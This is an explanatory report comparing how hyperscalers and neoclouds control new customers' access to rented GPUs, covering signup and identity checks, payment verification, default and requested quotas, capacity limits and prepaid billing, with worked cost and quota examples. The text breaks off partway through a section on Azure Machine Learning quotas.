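# How cloud providers gate GPU access for new customers: hyperscalers and neoclouds compared

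## What stands between a new customer and a rented GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same design suits neural networks, whose arithmetic is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and GPUs now carry much of the world's AI work. One GPU is seldom enough for that work. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so running it takes two Nvidia H100s, data-centre GPUs that many clouds rent out and that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training takes far more GPUs, because they must hold much more than the parameters and process an enormous amount of text in weeks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in an old customer statement published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that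 it had to spread its models across large clusters of GPUs to train them.

A full rack of 72 Grace Blackwell 300 systems, one of Nvidia's recent designs, cost about $5 million in mid-2026, 潘 reported in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, drawing on the technology news site The Information. Few newcomers can afford one, so most rent. Before renting to them, a cloud provider checks, with varying care, who they are, whether they will pay and how many chips they may use.

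### Who rents out GPUs, and on what terms

The largest general-purpose cloud companies, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. They sell hundreds of services, including GPU rental, at enormous scale. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, written for Nvidia by Buck (2026), describes plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to AWS data centres in 2027 and 2028.

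A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting GPUs. In *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), Synergy Research Group estimates that neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025, with fourth-quarter revenue more than three times that of a year earlier. Sources disagree on which companies qualify. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, limits the term to companies with no traditional cloud business, which excludes Vultr, and classes Vast.ai as a marketplace, where GPU owners offer their hardware to renters. Runpod, itself a neocloud, includes Vast.ai. Its *What is a neocloud?* acknowledges that the word covers businesses with little in common, from operators that lease whole clusters on contracts of months or years to self-service platforms that rent a single GPU for 20 minutes to anyone who signs up on a website.

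CoreWeave is the best-known of the contract-led operators. OpenAI alone has signed for more than $22 billion of its services, according to CIO Dive. Some companies offer both contracts and hourly rentals. Nebius rents by the hour at published prices, and in one quarter of 2026 it also signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each, as Reuters reported in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* (2026). The checks a customer faces therefore depend a good deal on what the customer is buying, not only on the type of provider.

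The three main ways to rent GPUs are on-demand, spot and reserved, and AWS offers a machine with eight H100s in all three. On-demand customers pay by the hour or second from launch until shutdown, with no commitment, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, a third-party listing, gave the on-demand price as $55.04 an hour in June 2026. The same machine cost as little as $16.53 an hour on spot terms, which let AWS take it back when it wants the capacity. A reservation sets the machine aside for a fixed period. AWS sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the machine at $41.53 an hour for US regions in August 2026, with the whole reservation fee due at booking.

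### The gates in order

A newcomer passes up to six gates on the way to a running machine, usually in the order below. Few customers meet all six.

To create an account, the customer gives an email address and usually a phone number, and accepts the provider's terms. This checks identity only loosely, by confirming that somebody controls the inbox and answers the phone.

**Payment check.** The customer adds a payment method, and the provider checks whether it works. This is only a modest test of ability to pay, because a card that clears a small charge may not cover a large one, and the person entering the number may not own the card. A free trial limits the risk by capping the bill. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, a free Azure account could spend no more than its $200 credit. Microsoft didn't offer this limit to pay-as-you-go customers, so it needed another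 way to cap the charges a new customer could run up.

Every new account starts with a **default quota**, which is the most of a resource it may use. *Automating quota management with Azure Quota REST API* explains that Microsoft sets one for each combination of subscription, region and machine type. AWS and Azure count machines, including GPU machines, by their virtual processors (vCPUs). The eight-H100 machine at AWS has 192 vCPUs, so an account with a quota of 191 for that group of machines cannot start one. Azure sets one quota for the machine family and another for all vCPUs in the region, and Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* says a new machine must fit under both. Some GPU families on Azure may start with a quota of zero. Google Cloud counts the GPUs themselves, by model and region, and also gives new accounts a global GPU quota. Account history is what matters for quotas, and a new customer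 lacks it.

A customer who needs more can request a **quota increase**, which software or a human reviewer approves or denies. Requests are free, according to Microsoft's *Quotas overview*, and customers can submit most of them directly through the Azure website, though hard limits need a support request. At this stage a provider may ask for the first time what the machines are for. In 2024 Microsoft asked for a "business justification" from customers who wanted a higher limit on total computing resources in its AI service, according to its *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Studio*. The provider then weighs the stated purpose along with the account's history. Because the customer writes the statement, its value as evidence depends on whether anyone checks it.

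**Free capacity.** The provider must have an idle machine at the chosen place and time. If a launch fails because none is available, the failure doesn't reflect any check on the customer. But providers make a commercial decision about how many machines to put in the on-demand pool, and 潘 reported that they may steer servers towards large customers when supply is tight, which leaves fewer for small ones.

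**Contract.** For big clusters, and sometimes for the newest chips, the provider wants a signed commitment. It then has reason to check whether the company exists and can still pay in the second year, which it can ignore when a customer pays by card. In SiliconANGLE's *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (2026), Aran Khanna, chief executive of the startup Archera, described the terms for Nvidia's B300 as a two-year commitment, a minimum payment and 25 to 30% of the money upfront. Khanna sells insurance on such commitments, and the terms are not universal. In August 2026, AWS was listing eight-B300 machines as Capacity Blocks at $112.32 an hour, with payment in advance but no multi-year term.

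Self-service neoclouds shorten this sequence. Runpod advertises that customers don't need to request a quota. But by default it limits each account's total spending to $80 an hour, which acts as a quota measured in dollars instead of processors. Customers can raise the limit only through Runpod's support staff.

### Quota and capacity

A quota gives a customer permission to rent a machine but doesn't guarantee that one is available, a distinction newcomers easily miss. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* states, "A quota is a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee." Similarly, a bank that grants a credit card limit of $5,000 promises to lend up to that amount, but not that the shop will have the goods.

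When a customer requests a machine, Azure separately checks whether the request fits within the subscription's quota and whether a machine of that size is free in the chosen region or zone. Either check can cause the launch to fail. Microsoft advises customers who have quota but find no machine to try another size, zone or region, or to pay for a capacity reservation. Google Cloud also warns that customers with quota may find no machine, and adds that one zone can run out while another in the same region still has machines.

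A reservation secures capacity, but the customer still needs quota. At Google Cloud, reserved GPUs count against quota like running ones, and Google keeps separate quotas for standard, spot and committed use. It lists no standard quota for its most powerful GPUs, from the H200 up. A customer approved to rent one kind of GPU on one set of terms may therefore not be approved for other kinds or other terms.

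The number of GPUs a customer can rent is the smallest of three numbers: how many the quota permits, how many are available, and how many the customer can pay for. Providers publish a fair amount about quotas, but available capacity changes by the hour and outsiders mostly cannot see it. Any estimate from published quotas is therefore an upper bound.

### Why providers gate at all

Microsoft says its limits are meant to prevent budget overruns due to fraud and to keep use within Azure's capacity. Google Cloud says its limits are meant to protect other customers from sudden spikes in use.

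The fraud problem comes from billing in arrears, also called postpaid billing. The provider meters what the customer uses and charges for it afterwards, so the customer is running on credit until the bill arrives. A staff reply in the Fly.io forum thread *Prepaid budget used up, rolled "directly" into billing* says that Fly.io, a small cloud company, meters all usage and sends a bill at the end of the month.

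For GPUs the credit is large. The AWS machine with eight H100s costs $55.04 an hour and a month has about 730 hours:

$55.04 × 730 ≈ $40,179

Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists the same monthly figure. If the card is stolen or the customer disappears, the provider can lose up to that amount on one machine, and up to about $200,000 on five. The list price is about the right measure of the loss if a paying customer was waiting for the machine, but the loss is smaller if the machine would otherwise have stood idle. The provider's exposure is roughly the number of machines times the hourly price times the hours before it collects payment or notices the problem. A quota caps the number of machines, so a low default makes sense for an account with no payment history.

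Prepayment limits how long a customer can run up unpaid charges. Runpod customers buy credits before they rent anything, and the company deducts charges every five minutes. When the balance reaches zero, Runpod stops the machines. An account spending the full default limit of $80 an hour could run up about $6.67 between deductions. If Runpod billed monthly in arrears, the same account could leave $58,400 unpaid. Vast.ai also requires prepaid credits and, according to its *Billing* documentation, schedules a customer's machines and data for deletion once the credits run out.

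Prepayment doesn't eliminate losses from card fraud, because the owner of a stolen card can dispute the charge weeks later, after the thief has spent the credits. Some credit balances also don't cap spending. Fly.io, for example, uses up a customer's credits first and then charges the rest to the card. Prepayment still gives providers much less reason to worry about whether new customers can pay, which probably accounts for part of the speed of neocloud signup, but it has no bearing on whether providers should know who those customers are.

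The other motive is rationing, which matters more when GPUs are scarce. In April 2026, Synergy Research Group described demand for GPU computing as outstripping what the hyperscalers could supply. Reuters reported in September that Nebius would raise its pay-as-you-go rates for selected Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21%, its second increase in three months. By late November the shortage was less clear, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. A lasting glut would weaken the case for rationing, and providers would probably grant quota more freely. They would still need to guard against fraud, because unpaid bills cause losses in any market, although lower rental prices would make those losses smaller.

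### The thinly identified customer

Providers built these gates around money and scarcity, and a customer can pass them while revealing very little. A thinly identified customer is one the provider knows only by an email address, a phone number and a working payment method. The provider has not verified an identity document or a company, and the customer has signed no contract beyond the standard terms.

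Most customers who provide little identification are ordinary, such as a student with a debit card or a founder who has yet to register a company, but the group can also include people with a reason to hide. These customers aren't necessarily anonymous, because a bank usually knows whose card it issued, and investigators may be able to trace a payment that the cloud provider can't link to a person.

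By definition, a thinly identified customer can create an account and pass the payment check. The customer then gets the default quota and can request more, though a reviewer may ask questions that tell the provider more about them. A negotiated contract normally means the customer is no longer thinly identified, because the provider learns who is signing. A short reservation paid in advance may not reveal who the customer is.

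## What does a provider learn about who its customer is?

Cloud providers use the phrase "identity verification" loosely. In AWS's short list of signup steps, it means entering a code sent to a phone. Microsoft uses it for a phone code and a card check. None of these checks involves a passport or any other identity document.

Learning who a customer is can mean four different things. A provider collects a name when the customer types one into a form. It verifies a payment method when it confirms with a bank or card network that the card or account works. Verifying a person takes more, because the provider has to match the name to an identity document or to the government register behind the document. To verify a company, the provider has to confirm that the business legally exists and, in a thorough check, find out who owns it.

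AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Runpod all collect some details from new customers and nearly always test a payment method. None has published a rule that routinely requires an identity document at signup worldwide, but they ask for one in particular countries or circumstances.

### What signup collects and what it checks

To open a standard AWS account, a customer gives an email address, an account name, a postal address and a phone number, according to AWS's *Sign up for Amazon (advanced)*. The customer must also enter a code that AWS sends by email and provide a valid payment method. AWS may then send a code to the phone. Activation usually takes a few minutes but can take up to 24 hours. The customer also chooses a personal or business account, but outside India the published steps don't include providing a company document, so the business label is self-declared.

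AWS is also testing a newer signup process with a limited number of customers. They log in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, enter a name and contact details, and confirm an email address. AWS "might" request payment information. If it does, it holds one dollar on the card for three to five days to verify the account and prevent fraud. Some customers may therefore open an account before AWS has any payment details, though they need to provide them to move to a paid plan.

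According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, the newer signup doesn't support enterprise agreements or net-terms billing, where the customer pays an invoice some time after receiving it. It includes EC2, AWS's service for renting machines, but customers who want to buy Capacity Blocks, the short GPU reservations, have to activate AWS's advanced features or use the standard signup. AWS presents the newer route as a simpler start for new developers and small teams, so excluding the reservations was probably a product decision and not an identity rule.

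Microsoft asks Azure customers for a phone number, a credit or debit card, and a Microsoft or GitHub account. It uses the phone and card to check that account holders are "real people and not bots" (*Build in the cloud with an Azure account*), which doesn't require establishing who they are. Microsoft may place a temporary hold of about a dollar on the card.

A customer signing up for Azure gives a country, name, email address, phone number and card details, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account*. The billing address must be in the country the customer selected. Microsoft doesn't accept virtual or prepaid cards, or internet-telephony numbers for the phone check. If the customer signs in through GitHub, Microsoft also receives the name and email addresses on that account and uses them to look for an existing Microsoft account. The GitHub name adds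 little to what Microsoft knows about the customer unless GitHub checked it.

Google Cloud relies more heavily on the card. It requires a payment method even for its free trial and says it uses the payment information to verify the customer's identity and reduce fraud. In some countries the customer must also verify a bank account. Google keeps a payments profile with a name, an address and, where the law requires one, a tax number.

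If a signup fails, Google Cloud tells the customer to make sure that the name, billing address and contact details exactly match those held by the card issuer or bank. A match is better evidence of identity than a working card alone, because Google can rely on some of what the bank knows about its customer without seeing the bank's documents. Google also analyses signals from the customer's network and browser, and a signup may fail if the customer connects through a virtual private network or proxy. These signals help Google judge whether a signup looks risky, but they don't reveal the customer's legal name.

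A Google Cloud trial account can't add GPUs or request more quota, so every GPU customer there has a paid account. Upgrading takes a few clicks in the console. Google collects payment details when the trial begins, and its upgrade instructions list no further proof of identity.

A newcomer can start at Runpod with $10 of prepaid credits. Runpod's *Billing overview* lists cards, cryptocurrency, and invoices for larger sums as ways to pay. Runpod accepts prepaid cards but asks for at least $100 per deposit made with one. Microsoft refuses prepaid cards, and Google may too. The difference makes sense because Microsoft and Google, unlike Runpod, need a card they can charge again.

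### What brings on a further check

The customer's country is the clearest trigger for an identity check. If a new customer gives AWS a contact or billing address in India, national cybersecurity rules require AWS to validate the customer's identity before granting access. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, an individual can use a tax card, a voter card or a driving licence, and a business can use a tax card or its certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the account matches the name associated with the document. It also asks for the main purpose of the account. AWS emails the result after signup.

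In India, AWS verifies the person or company, but its published steps don't include verifying a company's owners. A business must name a "key managerial person", who can be a director, the head of operations or someone else in charge of operations. This gives AWS a responsible individual, who may own none of the company.

Google Cloud also appears to ask Indian customers for documents, although the evidence is two posts on its community forum. In *Being an Indian individual, how can i setup and verify billing*, the user goga, an individual with no organisation to document, quoted a message in which Google said it could not verify the user's business information. Google would accept documents such as a certificate of incorporation, a tax registration or a partnership deed, together with proof of the organisation's current address, such as a utility bill from the last 60 days.

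In the other post, *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)*, an employee setting up billing for a company asked whose identity document to upload. A reply distinguished between verifying the business and verifying a person, and said that an authorised representative could use their own document instead of the owner's. This is one forum answer and not official policy. If it is right, Google's check on Indian companies, like AWS's, ties the account to a registered business and a named individual without establishing who owns the business.

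Suspicious activity can also lead to a document request. Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*, updated in May 2026, says that "on rare occasions" Google may respond by asking for a government-issued photo ID and an image of the card or a bank statement. Google uses even the photo ID to check whether the customer is authorised to use the payment method.

Google leaves the billing account and its projects active during this check, and may suspend the account if the documents don't arrive by the deadline in its email. The customer may already have rented machines by then. Such a check limits losses from a stolen card, but it can't be a condition of entry. Google has a separate procedure for its Marketplace, where customers buy third-party products. Google Cloud's *Verify your identity* gives them 30 days to comply once Google has asked.

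AWS tells customers whose activation is delayed to check for emails requesting more information. Two posts on its support forum suggest what it may ask for. Subair, whose account AWS had suspended for about three days, reported uploading a government-issued ID and a document verifying the payment method. In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, a customer living outside the United States with a US-registered company reported sending the company's founding document, its tax number confirmation, a bank statement, a cover letter and a tax form. The customer said AWS had repeatedly rejected these documents without a clear explanation.

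These are individual, one-sided complaints. They show that AWS sometimes examines personal and company documents outside India, but not how often it does so or what triggers the checks. People whose accounts open without trouble have little reason to post on a support forum, so the forum will make such checks look more common than they are.

**How a customer pays** can also affect what the provider learns. Runpod tells customers to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first cryptocurrency payment. KYC ("know your customer") means verifying who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it wants the service for, before providing the service. Runpod takes cryptocurrency through outside payment processors. It is unclear from this wording whether every such customer is checked, and whether Runpod or the processor does the checking. If the processor does, Runpod may learn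 only that the customer passed.

Some people who pay Runpod in cryptocurrency may face a stricter identity check than those who pay by card. A likely reason is that no card-issuing bank backs a cryptocurrency payment.

A provider can learn about a customer's company when the customer applies to pay by invoice. Google Cloud normally charges new customers automatically. To switch to monthly invoices, a customer must apply through a form and meet several conditions, including being a business registered for at least a year and expecting to spend at least $40,000 a year. Approved customers pay by cheque or wire transfer and can raise their project and quota limits, so Google ties evidence about the company directly to more access.

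For GPU customers the spending condition is not very demanding. One H100's share of the eight-GPU machine at AWS costs $55.04 ÷ 8 = $6.88 an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

$6.88 × 8,760 ≈ $60,300

At that price, a customer running one H100 all year would spend well over Google's minimum. A new startup is more likely to fail the one-year registration rule.

Customers can arrange business invoicing with Runpod's sales team for transactions over $5,000. A small company spending at the default limit of $80 an hour could reach that figure in 62.5 hours. Sales staff will presumably want to know whom they are invoicing, but Runpod doesn't list any required documents.

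At both thresholds, invoicing becomes an option, but the provider doesn't insist on knowing more about the customer. Neither Google's invoicing rules nor Runpod's billing rules require a customer to switch to invoices after spending a certain amount. Google requires customers who pay by monthly invoice to be established businesses, but doesn't require this of customers who keep paying by card, even if they spend the same amount. Spending may still matter indirectly, if a sudden rise in usage looks suspicious or if a customer needs a higher quota.

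The following table compares the published processes. "Company verified" means only that the provider confirms the business exists, since none of these processes includes a step to identify its owners.

| Provider and route | Details collected | Payment method verified | Person verified | Company verified | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Name, address, email, phone | Yes | No document at signup; phone code possible | Not at signup | November 2026 |
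| AWS, newer route | Name, contact details, email, outside login | Sometimes | No document at signup | Not at signup | September 2026 |
| AWS, India | As standard, plus purpose of account | Yes | Yes, for personal accounts | Yes, for business accounts | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, by card | Name, country, email, phone | Yes | Phone code only | Not at signup | August 2026 |
| Google Cloud, by card | Name, address, tax number where required | Yes | Photo ID on rare occasions | Not routinely; invoicing requires a registered business | August 2026 |
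| Runpod | Account email, payment details | Yes, by payment in advance | Any required KYC check for cryptocurrency | No published step; sales staff arrange invoices | September 2026 |

All four companies learn little about who an ordinary card customer outside India is. The hyperscalers collect a few more details, and Google compares some of them with bank records, but their routine signup doesn't verify the customer's identity. The hyperscalers don't normally check documents, so skipping that check can't explain why signup at Runpod is fast. If newcomers do find it harder to get GPUs from a hyperscaler, the cause must mostly be a later restriction, such as the default quota.

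Runpod is only one neocloud, and its billing rules are no guide to the practice of contract-led operators such as CoreWeave.

### The data providers already hold

Providers also learn about customers from sources other than signup. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud providers already knew about their customers and whether governments could use that information to oversee the most advanced AI development. It drew on conversations, public information and the privacy policies of six providers: AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and the neoclouds CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. The three neocloud policies dated from 2022.

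They sorted the data into five categories:

- Customer information, such as names, billing addresses, card data, internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access.
- Billing-related technical information, mainly which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours.
- Technical information about the cluster, a group of linked machines, including its power consumption and the traffic between machines.
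- Technical information about each machine, such as how heavily its AI chips and their memory are working. Some providers collected this and others could.
- The workload itself, meaning the customer's code, data and training settings. Providers typically could not inspect or keep this, by design.

The categories differ greatly in reliability. Customers supply much of the customer information, and Heim and colleagues warned that some could falsify it. Billing records come from the provider's own meters, and Heim and colleagues judged them very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. A provider can therefore be confident that an account ran eight H100s for 40 hours but much less sure whose account it is.

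Heim and colleagues marked customer information as already collected, and their fuller list included government-issued identity documents, bank details, tax identifiers and information about the people in a customer's organisation. A privacy policy covers everything a company may collect from any customer, including one under investigation for fraud or with a billing address in India, so it doesn't show that the company holds all of it for each customer. The signup rules of 2026 suggest that providers hold no identity document for most customers who pay by card.

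The paper focused mainly on much larger customers. It considered identity verification likely to be feasible for those seeking enough chips to train a frontier model, because there are so few of them. It suggested borrowing from "enhanced due diligence", the closer scrutiny that banks give to risky clients, for these customers. This can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own or control it. A provider could afford such checks on a customer renting tens of thousands of chips, but they would make no commercial sense for someone spending $10, and the paper didn't propose them for customers that small.

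Ordinary signup has changed little since then, and some of the changes let customers provide less at the start. In May 2024, Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* divided Azure signup into personal details, a phone check, a card check and an agreement. A version on Microsoft's Azure China documentation site had the same four parts in March 2026. AWS has added the route on which it might not ask for payment details at first. The US Department of Commerce had proposed identity checks on foreign customers shortly before Heim and colleagues published, but AWS, Microsoft and Google describe no signup step that applies such a check to foreign customers in general.

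Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout*, reported that customers in the United States can now buy selected Marketplace software without an AWS account, using a card and either an email address or a social login. This "express checkout" does not cover GPU rental, for which AWS still requires an account.

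## How many GPUs can a new AWS, Azure or Google Cloud account use?

A new account usually can't use any GPUs on ordinary rented machines. AWS publishes a default quota of zero for its GPU machines. Google Cloud publishes no starting number, but a few users on its forum report zero. Microsoft's documents are inconsistent, but Azure's starting quota is most likely zero too. A new customer who has passed the payment check therefore still has to request quota before renting a GPU.

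The exceptions are in managed services, where the customer supplies a model or a program and the provider runs the machines. Google Cloud and Microsoft each describe one such service that gives paying customers some GPU quota without a request.

### AWS: zero vCPUs

AWS sorts its machines into groups and limits how many vCPUs an account can run in each. P machines have AWS's most powerful Nvidia GPUs, such as the H100. G machines have smaller GPUs, suited to graphics and to running trained models. Trn machines use Trainium, AWS's own AI chip.

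AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas of 0 vCPUs for P machines, for Trn machines, and for G and VT (video-processing) machines combined. The default for the "Standard" group, which has no GPUs, is 5 vCPUs. Each quota covers one account in one region, and customers can ask AWS to raise it.

New AWS accounts start with a limit of 0 vCPUs for machines with very large memories or reprogrammable chips, as well as for those with AI chips. AWS seems to be cautious about expensive or specialised hardware in general, which fits concern about customers' unpaid bills better than concern about how they use AI.

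This list is from the guide to AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, and AWS warns that details may vary by region. The spot list in AWS's general guide has the same pattern, so quotas are unlikely to differ much elsewhere. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists 0 vCPUs for the P, Trn, and G and VT groups, and 5 for Standard. A new account therefore can't rent GPUs on the cheaper, interruptible terms either.

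AWS sets separate quotas for spot and on-demand machines and counts usage against them differently. A spot request uses quota even while it is waiting for a machine. On-demand machines use quota only while they run, so a customer can free some by stopping one, but an on-demand capacity reservation counts even if it is unused.

Counting GPUs in vCPUs makes the quota a loose measure of computing power. In August 2025, AWS introduced an instance size with a single H100 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available*, 2025). It counts as 16 vCPUs, compared with 192 for the eight-H100 size (AWS, *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*). This cut the quota needed for a first H100 by more than 90%, but a new account with a quota of zero still can't start one.

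The same AWS guide counts a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, as 96 vCPUs, and a machine with eight of the newer B200s as 192. A customer with a P quota of 192 vCPUs could run any one of these:

- 8 B200s, in one machine
- 8 H100s, in one machine
- 192 ÷ 16 = 12 H100s, in twelve separate machines
- (192 ÷ 96) × 8 = 16 A100s, in two machines

AWS lets customers switch between machines in a group without another request, as long as they stay within the group's total quota. From a quota of 192, an outsider can estimate how many GPUs a customer can run, but not which ones or whether they sit together in one machine. Their location matters for training because GPUs in the same machine exchange data much faster than GPUs in separate ones.

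AWS sets a separate vCPU quota for each group of machines. The g4dn.xlarge, the smallest machine in one of AWS's G families, has 4 vCPUs. A new account has 5 vCPUs of Standard quota but still can't start a g4dn.xlarge, because that machine counts against the G and VT quota.

At launch, AWS offered the single-H100 machine on demand and as spot instances in London, Mumbai, Jakarta, Tokyo and São Paulo. In its US regions, it sold the machine only through Capacity Blocks, which are short reservations. A quota increase applies to one region, so a customer who had obtained 16 vCPUs of P quota in Virginia couldn't have used them in London.

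AWS also raises quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows. This probably does little to help a newcomer get a first GPU, because an account that can't start a GPU machine has no GPU usage. AWS doesn't say whether heavy use of other machines would raise the GPU quotas.

AWS offers new customers a free plan and a paid plan. For accounts opened since 15 July 2025, the machine types eligible for AWS's free tier are small and have no GPUs. AWS says the free plan also excludes services and features that could use up the customer's credits. Upgrading to the paid plan gives access to these, but the published GPU quotas for a paid account are still zero.

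### Google Cloud: two quotas at once

At Google Cloud, which counts the GPUs themselves, a new machine has to fit under both the regional quota for its GPU model and the global quota, which Google labels GPUS_ALL_REGIONS:

GPUs a project can add = the smaller of (regional quota − GPUs of that model in use there) and (global quota − all GPUs in use)

A Google Cloud project's global GPU quota limits how many GPUs it can run across all regions. If a project has quotas for eight H100s in Iowa and eight in the Netherlands but a global quota of eight, it can run only eight in total. If its global quota is zero, it can run none. A new customer who requests only a regional quota may receive it and still be unable to start a GPU machine. Google Cloud tells customers to request both regional and global quotas.

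The regional quota must also match the rental terms. Google Cloud's *GPU quota* covers "confidential" machines, which protect data during processing. To run one with an H100, a customer needs the spot version of the regional H100 quota plus the global quota. For a similar machine with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, Google accepts either standard or spot quota.

Until a customer requests spot quota for a project, the project's spot machines count against its standard quota. After the request, they count only against spot quota, and the customer can't reverse this. A project with a standard quota of eight GPUs and a newly approved spot quota of two could therefore run fewer spot GPUs than before.

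Google requires less than its rivals in that customers need no separate CPU quota to rent machines with L4, A100 or H100 GPUs. They do need one for the older T4, which runs on general-purpose machines.

Google doesn't publish how many GPUs a new paid account starts with. It says only that quotas differ between projects and may rise with use. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, the forum user miend asked how to raise a personal project's GPU quotas above zero, despite having an account with a long billing history. If an established customer can have a quota of zero, a new one probably can't count on more. This is only one case, though, and Google sets quotas by project, so a new project may start with the lowest quota even on an old account.

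Google Cloud **free-trial accounts** cannot use GPUs or request quota increases until the customer upgrades to a paid account. Google Cloud says the upgrade unlocks GPUs, but the customer still needs quota at both levels. Customers who upgrade keep any remaining part of the trial's $300 credit until 90 days after signup.

A trial user may mistake the ban for a shortage. In the forum thread *Can't create instances with GPUs, Am I doing something wrong*, the user hydrodog tried for two days to start GPU machines and wrote a script to try every region. The error messages reported a lack of available resources. A volunteer expert replied that trial accounts can't use GPUs, but added that paid customers can run into real shortages. Hydrodog had entered a credit card and didn't know whether the account was still on the trial, so the thread doesn't establish the cause. But if the ban can produce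 the same error as a shortage, newcomers' complaints that Google has run out of GPUs are poor evidence about its capacity.

In another post, *$300 Free Trial is useless without GPU Quota*, a trial user described a quota of zero for L4s in one of Google's managed services and a request for a single GPU that was still pending. According to Google's documentation, a trial customer shouldn't be able to make such a request. The website may accept requests that Google then refuses, so the pending status may not mean that approval was possible.

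### Azure: the subscription type matters

Azure sets quotas for each subscription, the billing arrangement under which a customer rents machines. In May 2026 Microsoft listed a default of 20 vCPUs per region for all of a subscription's machines combined, 20 for each machine series, and 20 for spot machines. It said the default is low for security reasons, and the limit prevents large deployments. Subscriptions under an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organisations, start at 350.

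Microsoft's other documents suggest that a new customer's default GPU quota is zero, although this list alone implies 20 vCPUs. A footnote to the list says that defaults vary by subscription type and machine series. In a May 2024 version of Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*, GPUs "default to zero cores". By June 2026, Microsoft was using softer wording for its Foundry AI service, where specialised GPU families "might default to 0".

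Both of those documents concern managed services, and the evidence for ordinary Azure machines is weaker. In *GPU's "Not available on subscription" for pay-as-you-go*, Bourne (2022) could set up basic machines but found every GPU machine marked as unavailable. A volunteer moderator replied that all subscriptions start with a limit of zero for the N series, Azure's GPU machines. That answer is second-hand and four years old, so zero is the best estimate for a new pay-as-you-go customer in 2026, not a rule that Microsoft clearly publishes.

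Azure's regional vCPU total would limit a new customer even if the quota for a GPU family did start at 20. The NC24ads A100 v4, a machine with one A100, has 24 vCPUs, so a customer with a regional total of 20 can't run it, whatever the family quota. Microsoft would need to raise both the family quota and the regional total. The NC4as T4 v3, with one T4, has only 4 vCPUs, so 20 would be enough for five of them.

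A low quota can also hide GPU machines from customers. In 2024, the Azure Machine Learning website by default showed customers only the machine sizes for which they already had quota, so a new customer with no GPU quota would have seen no GPU machines without switching to the full list.

Azure customers with pay-as-you-go subscriptions can request a higher GPU quota, but Microsoft doesn't allow increases for free trial or Azure for Students subscriptions. If the default GPU quota is zero, customers on those subscriptions can't rent a GPU machine until they upgrade to pay-as-you-go.

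Startups that Microsoft sponsors may have the same problem. In *Creating a subscription that can access GPU compute*, Neely (2026) reports having Microsoft for Startups credits and offering to pay for GPUs by card. Each time Neely created what looked like a pay-as-you-go subscription, Microsoft refused GPU quota because it classed the account as a "benefits" account. A moderator working for Microsoft said that subscriptions created within the programme aren't eligible for GPU quota, even after the customer adds a payment method. A new subscription within the same organisation may inherit the classification, so Neely needed a pay-as-you-go subscription entirely separate from the programme.

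This is a reply to one customer, not a published policy, but it suggests that Microsoft cares more about who pays for the GPUs than about how well it knows the customer. According to the moderator, an unknown customer with a credit card can request GPUs, but a startup that Microsoft has accepted into a programme can't, even though Microsoft presumably knows at least as much about the startup.

### Managed services keep separate quotas

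GPU quota for ordinary virtual machines generally doesn't carry over to managed services, or vice versa. New accounts also start with a quota of zero for most managed services.

SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building and running models, counts whole machines instead of vCPUs, with a separate quota for each machine type and use. A customer may therefore be allowed to train a model on one type of machine but not to host the finished model on that type. The website AWS Fundamentals lists 1,864 SageMaker quotas, 1,775 of which customers can ask to increase.

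*Amazon SageMaker AI endpoints and quotas*, which lists defaults for new accounts, gives a quota of zero for machines with A100s in Studio, SageMaker's online workspace. AWS Fundamentals lists a quota of zero for serving models from one of the larger G machines. AWS sets each quota separately, so these examples don't prove that every GPU quota starts at zero. Many machines without GPUs also start at zero, while a few small ones start at between one and four.

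Some of the larger numbers in the SageMaker list are misleading. For example, HyperPod, the part of SageMaker meant for big training clusters, allows up to 20 machines per cluster by default, but a new account can't use any because the default total across all of a customer's clusters is zero.

Azure Machine Learning has its own quota. The 2024 document gave a default of 24 to 300 dedicated vCPUs per region, depending on the subscription type, with GPU families at zero. It also listed a single limit, across all machine families, of 100 to 3,000 further vCPUs of "low-priority" capacity, which Azure can take back. As worded, this limit could have covered GPU machines, but Microsoft didn't say so, and its 2026 Foundry document has no such figure.

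Customers who use Azure Machine Learning to serve a model need more quota than the machines they rent would suggest. For many machine sizes, Microsoft sets aside an extra 20% for upgrades and rounds up to a whole machine:

Quota needed = (1.2 × number of machines, rounded up) × vCPUs per machine

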